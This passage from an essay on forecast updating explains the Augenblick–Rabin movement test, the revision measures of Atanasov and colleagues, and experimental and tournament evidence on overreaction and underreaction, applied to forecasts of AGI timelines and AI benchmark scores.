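A coherent person has a = 1 and b = 1. A value of a below 1 means that they give too little weight to the evidence, and a value of b below 1 means the same for what they already believed. The forecaster who stopped at 40% fits a = 0.48 with b = 1, but also fits a = 1 with b = 1.56, which would mean that they gave the evidence full weight but exaggerated their original doubts. Distinguishing the two explanations requires a set of revisions with different starting points and different evidence.

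Outside the laboratory, nobody knows the correct Bayes factor for a benchmark score, so readers of forecast logs usually need measures that don't require one.

### How often and how far

*Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) uses three numbers to describe a forecaster's habits. In its example, a hypothetical forecaster estimates the probability that Bashar al-Assad would cease to be president of Syria by May 2020, entering 25%, then 25% again, then 45% and finally 9%. The frequency of revision is 3, because the paper counts the first forecast but not the repeated one. The share of re-entered forecasts is one in four. The mean absolute revision is 28 percentage points, the average of the 20-point rise and the 36-point drop.

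These measures describe behaviour, and a large or small value isn't a fault in itself. The mean absolute revision also depends on how often a forecaster records a forecast. A forecaster who goes from 30% to 52% in one step averages 22 points, but one who stops at 41% on the way averages 11, although both end up with the same credence. The mean should therefore be reported with the number of revisions. The share of re-entered forecasts captures information that most logs lose. Entering 25% a second time shows that the forecaster reconsidered the question, while a month without entries could mean that they reconsidered it or forgot about it.

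Once a question has resolved, the same numbers can be used to test roughly whether revisions were too large or too small. Atanasov and colleagues recalculated each forecaster's series with every revision 30% larger or 30% smaller, and checked whether the final forecast would have scored better. In the Assad example, larger revisions give 25%, 51% and about 4%, and smaller ones give 25%, 39% and about 14%. Assad was still president in May 2020, so the larger revisions would have scored better. One question isn't enough to draw a conclusion, but if larger revisions improved scores across hundreds of questions, the forecasters would have been revising too little.

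This test misses swings between the first and last forecasts. Stretching every revision by 30% also stretches the net change by 30%, and nothing else affects the final number unless the series hits 0 or 100%. The rise to 45% and back therefore makes no difference to the result, and a forecaster who swung widely for a year could get the same result as one who went straight from 25% to 9%.

### Movement and uncertainty reduction

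*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019 manuscript; journal article 2021) presents a test that counts swings back and forth. Using it doesn't require knowing the correct Bayes factors or, in most cases, the outcome. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a series of probabilities. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is highest, at 0.25, when p is 50% and falls to zero when p is 0% or 100%. Uncertainty reduction is the fall in p(1 − p) from the start of the series to the end. For a coherent forecaster, movement and uncertainty reduction are equal on average, so a forecaster who makes many large revisions should, on average, also become more certain.

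The proof takes a few lines. For a single revision from p to q, the excess of movement over uncertainty reduction is

> (q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

Multiplying out either side gives 2p² − 2pq − p + q. Before the revision, the forecaster knows p but not q, so 2p − 1 is a fixed number. By the martingale property, the expected value of q is p, so p − q has an expected value of zero, and so does (2p − 1)(p − q). The same holds for every later revision, so the expected total is zero, whatever kind of evidence comes in and whenever it arrives.

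If the series runs until the question resolves, the final uncertainty is zero, so the expected movement must equal the initial uncertainty. Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two tosses of a fair coin. An observer starts with a 25% credence that both will land heads, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the credence drops to zero and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, the credence rises to 50% and then goes to 0 or 100%, for a movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the expected movement is the average of 1/16 and 5/16, which is 3/16.

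The test has to use squared revisions, because the plain sizes of a coherent forecaster's revisions can add up to any total if the steps are small enough. Someone who starts at 50% and moves one point at a time moves a total of 2,500 points on average before reaching certainty, as Kwa's calculation implied. With steps of a tenth of a point, the average total is 25,000 points. The expected sum of squares is 0.25 in both cases.

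### Why one short series proves nothing

Suppose the forecaster in the six-hour example, after moving from 30% to 52% on the pass, drops to 40% when the next model does worse than expected and to 25% after a slow year. The squares of the three changes add up to a movement of 0.0853, but uncertainty falls by only 0.0225, from 0.21 to 0.1875.

| Revision | Squared change | Fall in uncertainty | Excess movement |
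|---|---|---|---|
| 30% to 52% | 0.0484 | −0.0396 | 0.0880 |
| 52% to 40% | 0.0144 | 0.0096 | 0.0048 |
| 40% to 25% | 0.0225 | 0.0525 | −0.0300 |
| Total | 0.0853 | 0.0225 | 0.0628 |

Movement is almost four times the uncertainty reduction, but this alone does not show that the forecaster revised badly. The first revision accounts for more than the whole excess, and it was exactly what Bayes' rule required. The forecaster happened to get the less likely result, which raises the figure. A miss was more likely and would have produced a negative excess, and the two balance in expectation.

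The verdict can also change when the question resolves. If AI research is not automated by the deadline, the credence falls from 25% to zero. Total movement is then 0.148, less than the uncertainty reduction of 0.21, so the forecaster has moved too little. If it is automated, the last revision alone adds 0.56 to the movement.

A single series can fail the test only if its movement is very large. For a question that starts at 30% and runs to resolution, the expected movement is 0.21. Movement can't be negative, so it can exceed 4.2 at most 5% of the time, or the average would be above 0.21. Augenblick and Rabin derive a stricter bound that lowers the limit to about 2.5. There is no similar lower limit. They imagine a politician who will win an election unless he commits a gaffe, and who has a 50% chance of getting through the campaign without one. If he gets through, a coherent observer's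 credence rises from 50% to 100% in tiny daily steps, which add up to almost no movement.

Readers with a single log can sometimes do better than the general test by looking for a specific pattern. Ten full swings between 20% and 30% produce a movement of only 0.2, which the general test would not flag, although the chance of that many swings is under half a percent, by the calculation in the last section. But the reader has to choose the two levels in advance, because anyone who searches a long series for a strange pattern afterwards will find one.

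For collections of forecasts, Augenblick and Rabin average the excess over all revisions and check how many standard errors the average lies from zero. They advise using this test only when total movement across the data is at least 3, a threshold based on simulations of more than 300,000 mixtures of coherent revisions. With that much movement, a test designed to wrongly flag coherent forecasters as incoherent 5% of the time did so less than 10% of the time in 97% of the mixtures. Reaching 3 would take about 35 series like the one in the table, or about 15 questions that started near 30% and ran to resolution.

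Fifteen questions may also be too few because forecasts on AI questions tend to move together. A forecaster who asks whether research will be automated by 2029, 2030 and 2032 will revise all three forecasts at once. These questions provide much less information than three unrelated ones, and a standard error that treats them as independent will be too small.

Meeting the threshold also doesn't guarantee that the test will detect a biased forecaster. Augenblick and Rabin ran another set of simulations with forecasters whose log-odds revisions were all 20% too large. The test detected the bias 10% of the time with ten series, 23% with thirty and 62% with a hundred. Checking whether revisions tend to reverse the previous revision was less effective, detecting the bias 14% of the time even with a hundred series. Finding no bias in a dozen questions is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster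 updates well.

### Noise, rounding and the meaning of an excess

A forecaster with coherent beliefs can still show excess movement if they report those beliefs with random error, because the error adds movement without reducing uncertainty. If the error has variance σ² and is independent from one entry to the next, it adds 2σ² to the expected excess at each revision. Augenblick and Rabin simulated a person who gets twenty signals, each right 75% of the time. Movement was only 2% too high when the noise spread most reports of a 50% belief across a ten-point band, and 8% too high when the band was twenty points wide.

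That is reassuring for a forecaster who revises twenty times, but less so for one who logs a forecast every day. If a forecaster stays near 30% and misreports by about three points in either direction, each entry adds 0.0018 to the expected excess. A hundred entries add 0.18, nearly as much as all the movement the question should produce from start to finish. Averaging entries over several days, which the last section suggested for people whose opinion depends on the day, would remove most of this excess. Whether to remove it depends on whether it comes from misreporting or from changes in what the forecaster believes. Augenblick and Rabin point out that large random changes in belief are a failure of updating, which a test should detect.

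Rounding has a less predictable effect on the ratio of movement to uncertainty reduction. For someone who rounds to the nearest five, a rise from 12.4% to 12.6% becomes a jump from 10% to 15%, but many other small changes disappear. In the same simulation, rounding to the nearest 1, 2 or 5 points changed the ratio by 0.2% or less, and rounding to the nearest 10 raised it by 9%. With signals of different accuracy, rounding to the nearest 5 left the ratio anywhere from 1% too low to 5% too high.

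Genuine excess movement has more than one possible cause. The formula (2p − 1)(p − q) is positive when a forecaster above 50% moves down or a forecaster below 50% moves up, so the test measures a tendency to drift back toward 50%. Overreacting to new evidence produces this drift, but so does giving too little weight to earlier information. Suppose a forecaster at 20% receives a signal that is right 80% of the time. The coherent response is to move to 50% if the signal is favourable and to about 6% if it isn't. A forecaster who counts the signal twice moves to 80% or 1.5%, for an average of 27% instead of 20%. One who reads the signal correctly but treats their earlier 4-to-1 odds against as 2 to 1 moves to 67% or 11%, for an average of 29%. Both show excess movement, but only the first overreacts to the signal. Similarly, a deficit can come from underreacting to evidence or from giving too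 much weight to an earlier view.

Forecasters who forget earlier evidence can still be perfectly calibrated. Augenblick and Rabin describe one who bases each forecast only on the latest signal. Events to which this person gives 75% happen 75% of the time, yet the forecasts keep moving up and down and never settle. A log can pass either the calibration test or the movement test and fail the other, because calibration compares each forecast with the outcome, while the movement test compares forecasts with each other.

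The movement test misses some errors. At exactly 50%, 2p − 1 is zero, so a person who always goes from 50% to 75%, whatever the evidence, shows no excess movement. A person who overlooks half the news also passes, as does one who updates soundly from a mistaken picture of the world. Augenblick and Rabin consider this tolerance partly an advantage. The test treats someone who writes in the log only four times a year as fairly as someone who writes daily.

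### Do revisions predict errors?

Economists usually study forecasts of quantities such as inflation, whose actual values are published every quarter, so they can test whether revisions predict errors. If outcomes are regularly higher than the forecast after an upward revision, the forecaster could have learned to revise further. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, tested whether errors and revisions were uncorrelated with past revisions, as they should be if each forecast uses all the information in the earlier ones. Correlating one revision with the next doesn't require an outcome, so it could work on a question about 2040. Nordhaus found a positive correlation in 50 of 51 tests, a sign that forecasters were slow to incorporate new information.

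Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, a working paper that became an influential article in 2015, fit a straight line to errors and revisions:

> outcome − forecast = constant + b × (forecast − previous forecast)

Suppose forecasters raise their inflation forecast from 2% to 3%, and the constant is zero. If b is 0.5, inflation will average 3.5% after such revisions, so they should have raised the forecast more. If b is −0.5, inflation will average 2.5%, so they raised it too much. A positive b therefore means underreaction, and a negative b means overreaction.

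When the forecast is an average over many people, the coefficient b can be read as a measure of how often they miss the news. If a share λ of forecasters don't look at the news in a given quarter and the rest update perfectly, the average forecast moves only a share 1 − λ of the distance it should. Dividing the remaining distance by the distance covered gives b = λ/(1 − λ). For American inflation forecasts from 1969 to 2010, Coibion and Gorodnichenko estimated b at 1.23, which makes λ about 0.55. On this reading, a typical forecaster takes in new information every six or seven months.

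Coibion and Gorodnichenko also set out a rival explanation. A forecaster who knows everything but dislikes looking inconsistent might minimise the squared error plus a penalty on the squared revision. That forecaster's errors depend on their revisions through the same equation, but b measures the size of the penalty. The regression alone therefore can't distinguish slow learning from concern for reputation. To separate the two explanations, they looked at groups with less of a public reputation to protect, including consumers, and found similar results.

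Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, ran the regression on individuals as well as on averages. The signs were mostly opposite, with individuals overreacting and the average underreacting. An invented example shows how this can happen. A crowd of forecasters expects a new model to score 50 on some test. Each tries the model privately and forms an impression of its score, but the impressions are so noisy that, on average, only a quarter of any difference from 50 is real. Someone with an impression of 58 should forecast 52, but they overreact and forecast 53. The score averages 52 when the impression is 58, so a revision of +3 goes with an average error of −1, and b is −1/3.

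If the model's true score is 58, the individual impressions scatter widely but average 58, because the noise cancels out. The average forecast is only 53, so a revision of +3 goes with an error of +5. That makes b for the crowd +5/3, even though everyone in it overreacted. Each person responded too strongly to their own impression and not at all to anybody else's. If everyone had been coherent, the average forecast would have been 52, and the crowd would have appeared to underreact even more.

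The median on a forecasting site can move slowly after each new AI model even when individual forecasters revise too far. But a slow median doesn't establish that individuals overreact. The economist Jeff Fuhrer, who also examined individual survey answers, found underreaction there too.

Noise distorts individual regressions, as it does the movement test. A typing error that raises today's forecast by one point also raises the revision by one and lowers the error by one, which biases b downward and makes the forecaster appear to overreact. A straight line can also fit the data badly. *Expectations Formation with Fat-tailed Processes* (2022) reports that in forecasts of companies' sales, the link between errors and revisions is strongly non-linear. Errors rise with revisions when revisions are small or moderate, but large revisions follow a different pattern. A forecaster could underreact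 to ordinary news and overreact to dramatic news, and a single coefficient would average the two responses.

### The problem with dates

AI forecasters often publish a year instead of a probability, typically the median, which is the year by which they think AGI has a 50% chance of existing. A series of years such as 2045, 2035, 2042 can't be judged for excessive swings in the way a series of probabilities can. Augenblick and Rabin prove that, without further information, no series of expected values (averages weighted by probability) can be shown to swing too much. For any series, they can describe a coherent forecaster who would produce it with a probability as close to 1 as one likes.

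A forecaster whose mean date is 2045 can be 99% sure of moving it to 2035 next year if they also see a 1% chance of learning something that moves it to 3035, because the weighted average of the two is still 2045. If the log contains only the means, a reader can't tell whether the forecaster had the year 3035 in mind. Probabilities don't allow this because they must stay between 0 and 1, so a 50-point move is large for anyone, whereas a ten-year move is large only in relation to how spread out the forecaster's dates were.

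The test can be used again if forecasters publish the spread of their distributions. Augenblick and Rabin show that the squared movement of an expected value must on average equal the fall in variance. A forecaster who thinks AGI equally likely to arrive at any time between the start of 2027 and the start of 2047 has a variance of about 33 squared years, which is also the expected total of their squared revisions until AGI arrives. A single six-year revision adds 36, slightly more than that total. Knowing only the mean and the outer limits of a distribution also helps, but less. Someone with a mean of 2046 who is certain that AGI will arrive between 2026 and 2126 can expect squared movement of at most 20 × 80 = 1,600, equivalent to sixteen revisions of ten years.

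The proof applies only partly to dates, because it allows remote possibilities in either direction, and an event that hasn't happened yet can't turn out to have happened already. Suppose that at the start of 2026 a coherent forecaster's mean date is 2036, ten years away. By the argument that limits the chance of a small credence doubling, the forecaster has at most an even chance of ever moving that mean to 2046. If the mean repeatedly jumped much later and came back, the pattern would eventually be evidence that the forecaster wasn't coherent.

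Most published AGI dates are medians, with good reason, since a forecaster who sees some chance that AGI never arrives has no finite mean. But medians don't have the martingale property, so a forecaster can reason correctly and still expect their median to move in a particular direction. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance to 2030 and a 40% chance to 2060, and will learn next year which is right. Their median today is 2030. Next year it will be either 2030 or 2060, with an average of 2042, so they can expect it to move later on average.

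A forecaster's median can also move by more than a decade when their probabilities have barely changed. Suppose someone is sure that AGI will arrive either by 2035 or after 2045. If their credence in the early date falls from 50.1% to 49.9%, their median moves more than ten years later, and it moves back if the credence rises again. Augenblick and Rabin give an example in which a coherent credence has a more than 90% chance of alternating between a value just above 50% and one just below it for a hundred rounds of evidence. A median that depended on that credence would jump back and forth throughout.

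Few forecasters have a ten-year gap in the middle of their distribution, so this is an extreme case, but the same ambiguity arises in ordinary ones. Suppose two people both move their median for AGI from 2040 to 2035. The first had been giving about 4% to each year in between, so their credence in AGI by 2035 has risen from 30% to 50%. The second had been giving each of those years 1%, so theirs has risen from 45% to 50%. The first revision is four times as large in percentage points, but the published medians are identical. A forecaster can avoid the ambiguity by logging probabilities for fixed years, such as by the end of 2030, 2035 and 2045, since each of these is an ordinary credence that has to obey the martingale property. With a whole distribution, a reader can apply the movement test by adding up movement and uncertainty reduction over all the years.

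A forecaster's median also moves later as time passes without AGI. The forecaster with the even spread from 2027 to 2047 has a median of 2037. If two years pass without AGI or any other news, the spread runs from 2029 to 2047 and the median becomes 2038. The forecaster could have predicted this shift with 90% confidence at the start. The other 10% is the chance that AGI arrives in those two years, on average nine years before 2037, which balances the 90% chance of the median moving one year later. How fast a median moves depends on the shape of the distribution. If a forecaster thinks the risk of AGI arriving is the same every year, the median moves one year later each year, and the forecaster can consistently put it ten years away for decades.

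A reader should therefore compare each new median with the median the old distribution would give after ruling out the years that have passed without AGI. If the forecaster with the even spread still gives a median of 2037 at the start of 2029, they have revised their forecast, although the log shows the same year twice. The two years without AGI had lowered their probability of AGI by 2037 from 50% to 44%, and they have since raised it back to 50% for some other reason.

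## Overreaction and underreaction in experiments and tournaments

Psychologists in the 1960s studied revisions with bags of poker chips, because anyone who knows their contents can calculate the correct revision. In Ward Edwards's best-known example (1968), one bag holds 700 red chips and 300 blue, and another holds 300 red and 700 blue. Someone picks a bag at random and draws twelve chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. Most people give a 70 to 80% chance that this is the mostly red bag, but the right answer is 97%. Four of the red chips cancel the four blue ones, and each of the other four multiplies the odds by 7/3, which brings them to about 30 to 1.

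An answer of 75% means odds of only 3 to 1, which a surplus of little more than one red chip would justify. Edwards called this error conservatism. As Atanasov and colleagues summarise his view, people revise in the right direction but not far enough.

A few years later Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described what seems to be the opposite error. People who learn striking details about a particular case tend to forget how common such cases are in general, which psychologists call base-rate neglect. In a forecast log, the forecaster's earlier credence serves as the base rate. Suppose a forecaster at 90% gives that credence only 80% of its proper weight in log-odds, and then reads mildly favourable news with a Bayes factor of 1.1. Their credence falls to 86%, even though the news should have raised it.

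The same person can make both errors, because one is about how much weight they give new evidence and the other about how much they give their prior beliefs. But laboratory studies of new evidence mostly found underreaction, as Edwards had. In 2019, the economist Daniel Benjamin reviewed about 500 experimental conditions from 21 papers and called underreaction "by far the dominant direction of bias". Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, noticed that whenever people in those papers had seen a single signal, it was at least 60% reliable. Much of the news that forecasters read is weaker evidence than that.

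### Weak and strong evidence

Augenblick and colleagues ran an experiment with two decks of cards, one green and one purple. A computer picked a deck with equal probability and drew one card. Participants knew how many diamonds and spades each deck held, saw the card's suit, and estimated the chance that it came from each deck. For example, if diamonds made up 55% of the purple deck and 45% of the green deck, a diamond had a 55% chance of coming from the purple deck. The correct probability for the more likely deck ranged from 50.5% to 95.3% in sixteen steps, equivalent to Bayes factors from 1.02 to about 20. The decks had 337 or 1,665 cards, which made the proportions hard to work out.

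The 500 participants nearly always moved in the right direction, and on average they moved further for stronger signals, though not by enough. They treated the weakest signals as more than twice as strong as they were and the strongest as about two thirds as strong. Overreaction gave way to underreaction at a reliability of 64%, which is a Bayes factor of about 1.8. A simple curve fits the averages well:

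> perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

Strength here is the absolute value of the natural logarithm of the Bayes factor. On this curve, someone who should answer 90% answers about 83%, and someone who should answer 55% answers between 56 and 57%, so overreacting to one weak signal does little harm. A simple urge to change the number doesn't explain the overreaction, because 96% of people answered exactly 50% when the two decks were identical and the card was uninformative.

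A second experiment, with 500 other people, varied the starting odds by adding more decks. The results were similar, with people switching from overreaction to underreaction at a reliability of 68%. Augenblick and colleagues found only slight base-rate neglect, and only with strong signals. But the experiment made the starting odds very clear, so it doesn't show how much weight people give to a probability they wrote down six months ago.

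Their explanation is that people usually know which way a piece of evidence points but have only a rough idea of how strong it is. Somebody with no idea of its strength would make the same moderate revision every time, which is too large for weak evidence and too small for strong evidence. A rough idea helps, but people who know it is rough will still shade their estimate of the strength toward the middle. Consistent with this, the pattern was stronger in people whose answers were erratic, in people who scored badly on a short reasoning test, and in the early rounds, before participants had practised. It was also somewhat stronger in people who said they were unsure of their answers, though that link was statistically weak.

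The explanation assumes that people pay attention to the evidence and agree on its direction. If they don't know whether a result is good or bad news, we would expect them to stay close to their original probabilities and underreact. This could easily happen with AI benchmarks. When a model scores higher than its predecessor but below the trend, readers can disagree about whether the result is good news.

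Card experiments resemble a mathematics exam, so Augenblick and colleagues also asked 500 basketball fans to predict games. Each fan saw the score with 2 minutes 40 seconds left in a quarter, along with each team's chance of winning, which an online calculator had estimated from past games. The fans then revised that chance after each of four made or missed shots. A basket late in the last quarter is much stronger evidence about the winner than the same basket in the first quarter. Fans gave first-quarter shots about 1.6 times the weight that the calculator implied, but they gave last-quarter shots less than two thirds of the implied weight.

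In the curve fitted to the basketball answers, people switch from overreaction to underreaction at a Bayes factor of about 1.2, well below the 1.8 and 2.1 of the card experiments. So there seems to be no fixed strength of evidence at which overreaction stops. That makes sense if people adjust their estimate of the evidence's strength toward what they think is typical of the setting. But it also means we can't infer from the card experiments whether forecasters will overreact to a benchmark score with a Bayes factor of 2.5.

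Small errors can add up for someone who follows AI news closely. Suppose a forecaster at 30% reads ten independent pieces of news about a new model, such as early users' reports, each with a Bayes factor of 1.1 in the same direction. Together they justify a credence of 53%. A forecaster who followed the first card experiment's curve for each piece would reach 65%, but would reach only 50% after a single test result of the same total strength. These figures extrapolate from single cards and may not hold if the news arrives in one batch, because participants reacted less to three cards shown at once than to one card of the same overall strength.

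People also seem to overvalue weak evidence when they decide what to look at. In an experiment reported in an earlier version of the paper, Augenblick and colleagues let participants pay to see up to three cards. Participants bought too many cards when the decks were nearly alike and too few when a card would have been very informative.

### Far from the outcome and close to it

Outside the laboratory, nobody knows how strong each piece of news is, so Augenblick and colleagues used the time left before the outcome as a stand-in. Today's news is a weak signal of the stock market's level in three months but a strong signal of its level tomorrow. They took probabilities from the prices of bets on about 260,000 sporting events and from roughly twenty years of options on the S&P 500 index of American shares. They compared movement with uncertainty reduction, the two quantities that are equal on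 average for a coherent forecaster.

In both markets, prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and too little when it was near. The probabilities implied by options prices swung for months while uncertainty hardly fell, and the excess movement disappeared or reversed in the last two weeks. These results are harder to interpret than those of the card experiments, because prices reflect attitudes to risk as well as beliefs, and time to the outcome is an indirect measure of the strength of the evidence. They are useful mainly because they show the same pattern among traders with real money at stake.

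Overreaction early in a series and underreaction late in it can cancel out in an average over the whole series. Augenblick and Rabin tested prices from Betfair, a betting exchange, and found that movement and uncertainty reduction were close to equal after they removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise. That result doesn't rule out such a pattern. Many AI questions have deadlines years away, so if forecasters show this pattern, their credences should swing too much now and respond too slowly in the final months.

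Whether people overreact or underreact also seems to depend on the question they are asked. Fan, Liang and Peng (2022), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, gave people the same signals for two tasks. People underreacted when judging the hidden state behind the signals and overreacted when revising a forecast of a future outcome. The version published in July 2026 attributes most of the gap to people using different mental shortcuts in the two tasks.

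People who follow AI benchmarks often forecast future scores and judge the current pace of progress at the same time. After a high score, they might raise their forecast of the next model's score too far, while hardly changing their probability that progress has entered a faster phase. It's less clear whether they would overreact or underreact on a question such as full automation by 2029, because it asks about a future outcome but also requires a judgement about the present state of AI.

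*Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) offers a related account, in which people first simplify a problem by focusing on whatever stands out and then process the simplified version imprecisely. The model predicts overreaction in complex settings and with noisy signals. AI forecasting has both features, but so does forecasting in many other fields, and none of these experiments involved forecasts about AI.

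### The Good Judgment Project

The largest body of evidence on real forecasts comes from a tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers helped lead the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. Its volunteers gave probabilities for questions about world politics and economics, and could revise them at any time until the question closed. The project scored their forecasts for every day that a question was open, so leaving an outdated forecast in place worsened a forecaster's score.

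In their 2019 manuscript, Augenblick and Rabin applied their movement test to the project's data on more than three thousand forecasters and nearly 300 events. On average, the forecasters showed 20% more movement than uncertainty reduction. People who moved more than others did on the same event tended to do so on other events too, which suggests that the excess partly reflects a lasting habit rather than bad luck with a few surprising questions.

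Atanasov and colleagues examined a narrower group from the same project, 515 people who had each revised at least one forecast on ten or more questions. Half of the 481 questions stayed open for 81 days or less. The average person entered two forecasts per question, an initial forecast and one revision, and the revisions averaged 20 percentage points. Superforecasters, the top 2% each season, entered 5.1 forecasts per question and revised by 11 points on average.

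Superforecasters worked in teams, while the 515 worked alone, so skill alone doesn't explain the difference between 11 and 20 points. But among the 515, too, people who made smaller revisions tended to be more accurate. To rule out luck on particular questions, Atanasov and colleagues repeatedly split the questions in half, measuring people's habits on one half and their accuracy on the other. They also divided people at the median for each habit, 1.6 forecasts per question and 19 points per revision. The Brier scores below run from 0 to 2, and lower is better in both columns.

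| Forecaster's habit | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Small, frequent revisions | 0.292 | 0.002 |
| Large, frequent revisions | 0.374 | 0.014 |
| Small, infrequent revisions | 0.394 | 0.010 |
| Large, infrequent revisions | 0.432 | 0.023 |

Revising more often tends to make each revision smaller, but the two habits were only weakly related here, with each accounting for less than 8% of the variation in the other. People who revised often knew more about politics, scored higher on open-mindedness and clicked on more news links, while those who made small revisions did better on tests of abstract reasoning but read no more news than others.

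How often people revised and how much they revised were both at least as stable as their accuracy. The correlation between the two halves of the questions was 0.98 for revision frequency, 0.79 for revision size and 0.75 for Brier scores. This is useful for questions about 2035 or 2040, because a reader can observe how a forecaster revises long before anyone can score the forecasts. People who made larger revisions in one half of the questions tended to score worse in the other half, but the correlation was 0.45, so many individuals don't fit this pattern.

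### How forecasters can move too much and revise too little

Atanasov and colleagues rescored the last forecasts as if everyone had made larger or smaller revisions. Revisions 20 to 30% larger would have improved the average Brier score by about 0.3%, while smaller revisions would have worsened it by up to 4%. About 65% of the forecasters would have scored better with larger revisions and 25% with smaller ones. The typical forecaster would have done best with revisions 10% larger.

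This suggests slight underreaction, whereas 20% too much movement suggests overreaction. The difference in samples can't fully explain the conflict, because Atanasov and colleagues also found excess movement when they ran the movement test on their own 515 forecasters. The excess averaged 0.074 per question for people who made large revisions. For people who made small ones, it was 0.006, which is hard to distinguish from zero.

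Both findings can hold because the rescoring uses only the last forecast, while the movement test adds up every change. For example, a forecaster might go from 30% to 60%, 20%, 50% and finally 15% on an event that doesn't happen. The squared changes, including the drop from 15% to zero when the question resolves, add up to 0.485, more than twice the initial uncertainty of 0.21. Yet if each revision had been 30% larger, the final forecast would have been more accurate, at 10.5% instead of 15%.

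But such swings can't be the main cause in this tournament, since the average person revised only once per question. Overconfident first forecasts are a more likely cause. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to each of many events and raises each to 20% after some news, and 30% of them happen. The revisions should have been twice as large, but the movement, including the final jumps to 0 or 100%, still averages 0.23, compared with an initial uncertainty of only 0.09. The forecaster fails the movement test badly despite revising too little, because the initial 10% was overconfident. Consistent with this, Atanasov and colleagues found more excess movement among people who revised rarely (0.044) than among those who revised often (0.024).

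Base-rate neglect can produce the same combination. It adds movement, but Augenblick and Rabin show that it also leaves a forecaster less certain than a coherent one. If the forecaster's last forecast is too close to 50%, a larger final revision away from 50% would improve it, even though the forecaster has already moved too much.

Approaching deadlines may also explain part of the 0.3%. About 73% of the tournament's classifiable questions asked whether an event would happen by a certain date, and ended without it happening. Forecasts on such questions should usually fall as the deadline approaches, a pattern that Lewis (2023) also defends as rational in *Rational predictions often update predictably*. If a forecaster lowers the probability too slowly, the final forecast will be too high, and making the downward revisions larger will improve accuracy. Such a forecaster has neglected the passage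 of time, but may have reacted to the actual news correctly or even too strongly.

The forecasters' errors probably differed by person, question and kind of information, so averaging the two results would not show that they revised by about the right amount. The 0.3% gain is also tiny compared with the difference between people. In the rescored data, those who made small revisions had an average Brier score of 0.22, about a quarter lower than the 0.29 of those who made large ones.

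### Small steps and good starting points

Atanasov and colleagues warn forecasters against making smaller revisions just because superforecasters revise by 11 points. When they rescored forecasts as if the revisions had been smaller, the scores were worse, even for people who already made small revisions.

People who made small revisions did better mainly because their first forecasts were better. A forecaster whose revisions were one standard deviation smaller than average had first forecasts 0.12 standard deviations more accurate, but last forecasts only 0.04 standard deviations more accurate. By the final third of the time a question was open, the size of people's revisions had no relation to their accuracy. Frequent revision had no relation to the accuracy of first forecasts, but it was the best predictor of the accuracy of last forecasts.

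Forecasters who start close to the right answer need to revise less. In the 2016 presidential election, FiveThirtyEight, an American forecasting site, published one model based on polls alone and another that added steadier information, such as economic indicators. The second model's forecasts moved less with each new poll. Making the polls-only model's forecasts move less would not have added the missing information.

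Small revisions can be a sign of poor forecasting in other settings. Atanasov and colleagues cite research on companies whose staff adjusted the predictions of a statistical model. Small adjustments made the predictions worse and large ones improved them. The staff may have made small changes to look attentive, and they were adjusting the model's predictions instead of their own.

Training gives better evidence about causes because the project randomly assigned about half of its participants to receive it. The course took about an hour and covered base rates, combining information from several sources, and updating on new information. It didn't recommend small revisions. Trained participants were roughly 8 to 10% more accurate over each season than untrained participants. Their revisions were 12% smaller, averaging 19 points compared with 22 for untrained participants. They also revised 15%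 more often, though the difference in frequency could be due to chance.

The experiment shows that the course improved accuracy and reduced the size of revisions, but not that smaller revisions caused the improvement. Atanasov and colleagues estimate that 29% of the course's benefit came through smaller revisions, with a confidence interval from 9% to 55%. That estimate assumes that nothing else affected both revision size and accuracy, but better first forecasts would have. A forecaster who learns to start from a base rate will score better and have less to revise, so the course may have worked mostly by improving first forecasts.

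The link between small revisions and accuracy may also depend on the type of question. On the 73% of questions where a deadline passed and nothing happened, forecasters who made smaller revisions were clearly more accurate. On the rest, the relationship was about a third as strong and could have been due to chance, though only 165 forecasters had answered enough of those questions to be included. Questions about whether an AI model will pass some score by December belong with this second group, because the model often does pass.

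Atanasov and colleagues also caution that their results may not apply where information arrives in a few large pieces, as in clinical drug trials. A major benchmark result is more like a trial result than like the daily news about Syria. In the six-hour example, moving from 30% to 52% was right, even though that is twice the superforecasters' average step.

### Psychologists before and after replications

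McDiarmid and colleagues (2021), in *Psychologists update their beliefs about effect sizes after replication studies*, came closer to testing a forecast log than the card experiments did. They asked research psychologists about their belief in several published effects before four large projects finished repeating the original experiments, and asked again after the results were in. They then compared the psychologists' revisions with those of a Bayesian model.

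The psychologists revised their beliefs about as much as they had predicted, but less than the model implied for someone who trusted the replications. McDiarmid and colleagues found no sign that the psychologists became more critical of a replication when its result went against what they already believed, or that personal investment in an effect made them revise less. Those who scored higher on intellectual humility revised slightly more.

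The forecasters look better here than political experts did in Tetlock's reputational bets, where the experts often failed to make the revisions implied by their own numbers. The result also shows a limit of conditional forecasts, since a forecaster can carry out a planned revision exactly and still revise too little. One would also expect underreaction from the card experiments, because a large replication is strong evidence.

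Whether the psychologists trusted the results matters because a little distrust can justify a much smaller revision. Suppose a replication has an 8% chance of finding nothing if the effect is real and a 95% chance if it isn't. Finding nothing then has a Bayes factor of about 12 against the effect, so someone who gave the effect a 60% probability should drop to 11%. But if they think there is a 30% chance that the team ran the study badly in a way that would hide any effect, the Bayes factor falls to 2.7 and they should drop only to 36%. The same arithmetic applies to a benchmark score that the developer may have inflated by training on similar tasks. If a forecaster records that suspicion as a probability before the score arrives, readers can better distinguish a justified small revision from an underreaction.

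## Anchoring on displayed figures and earlier forecasts

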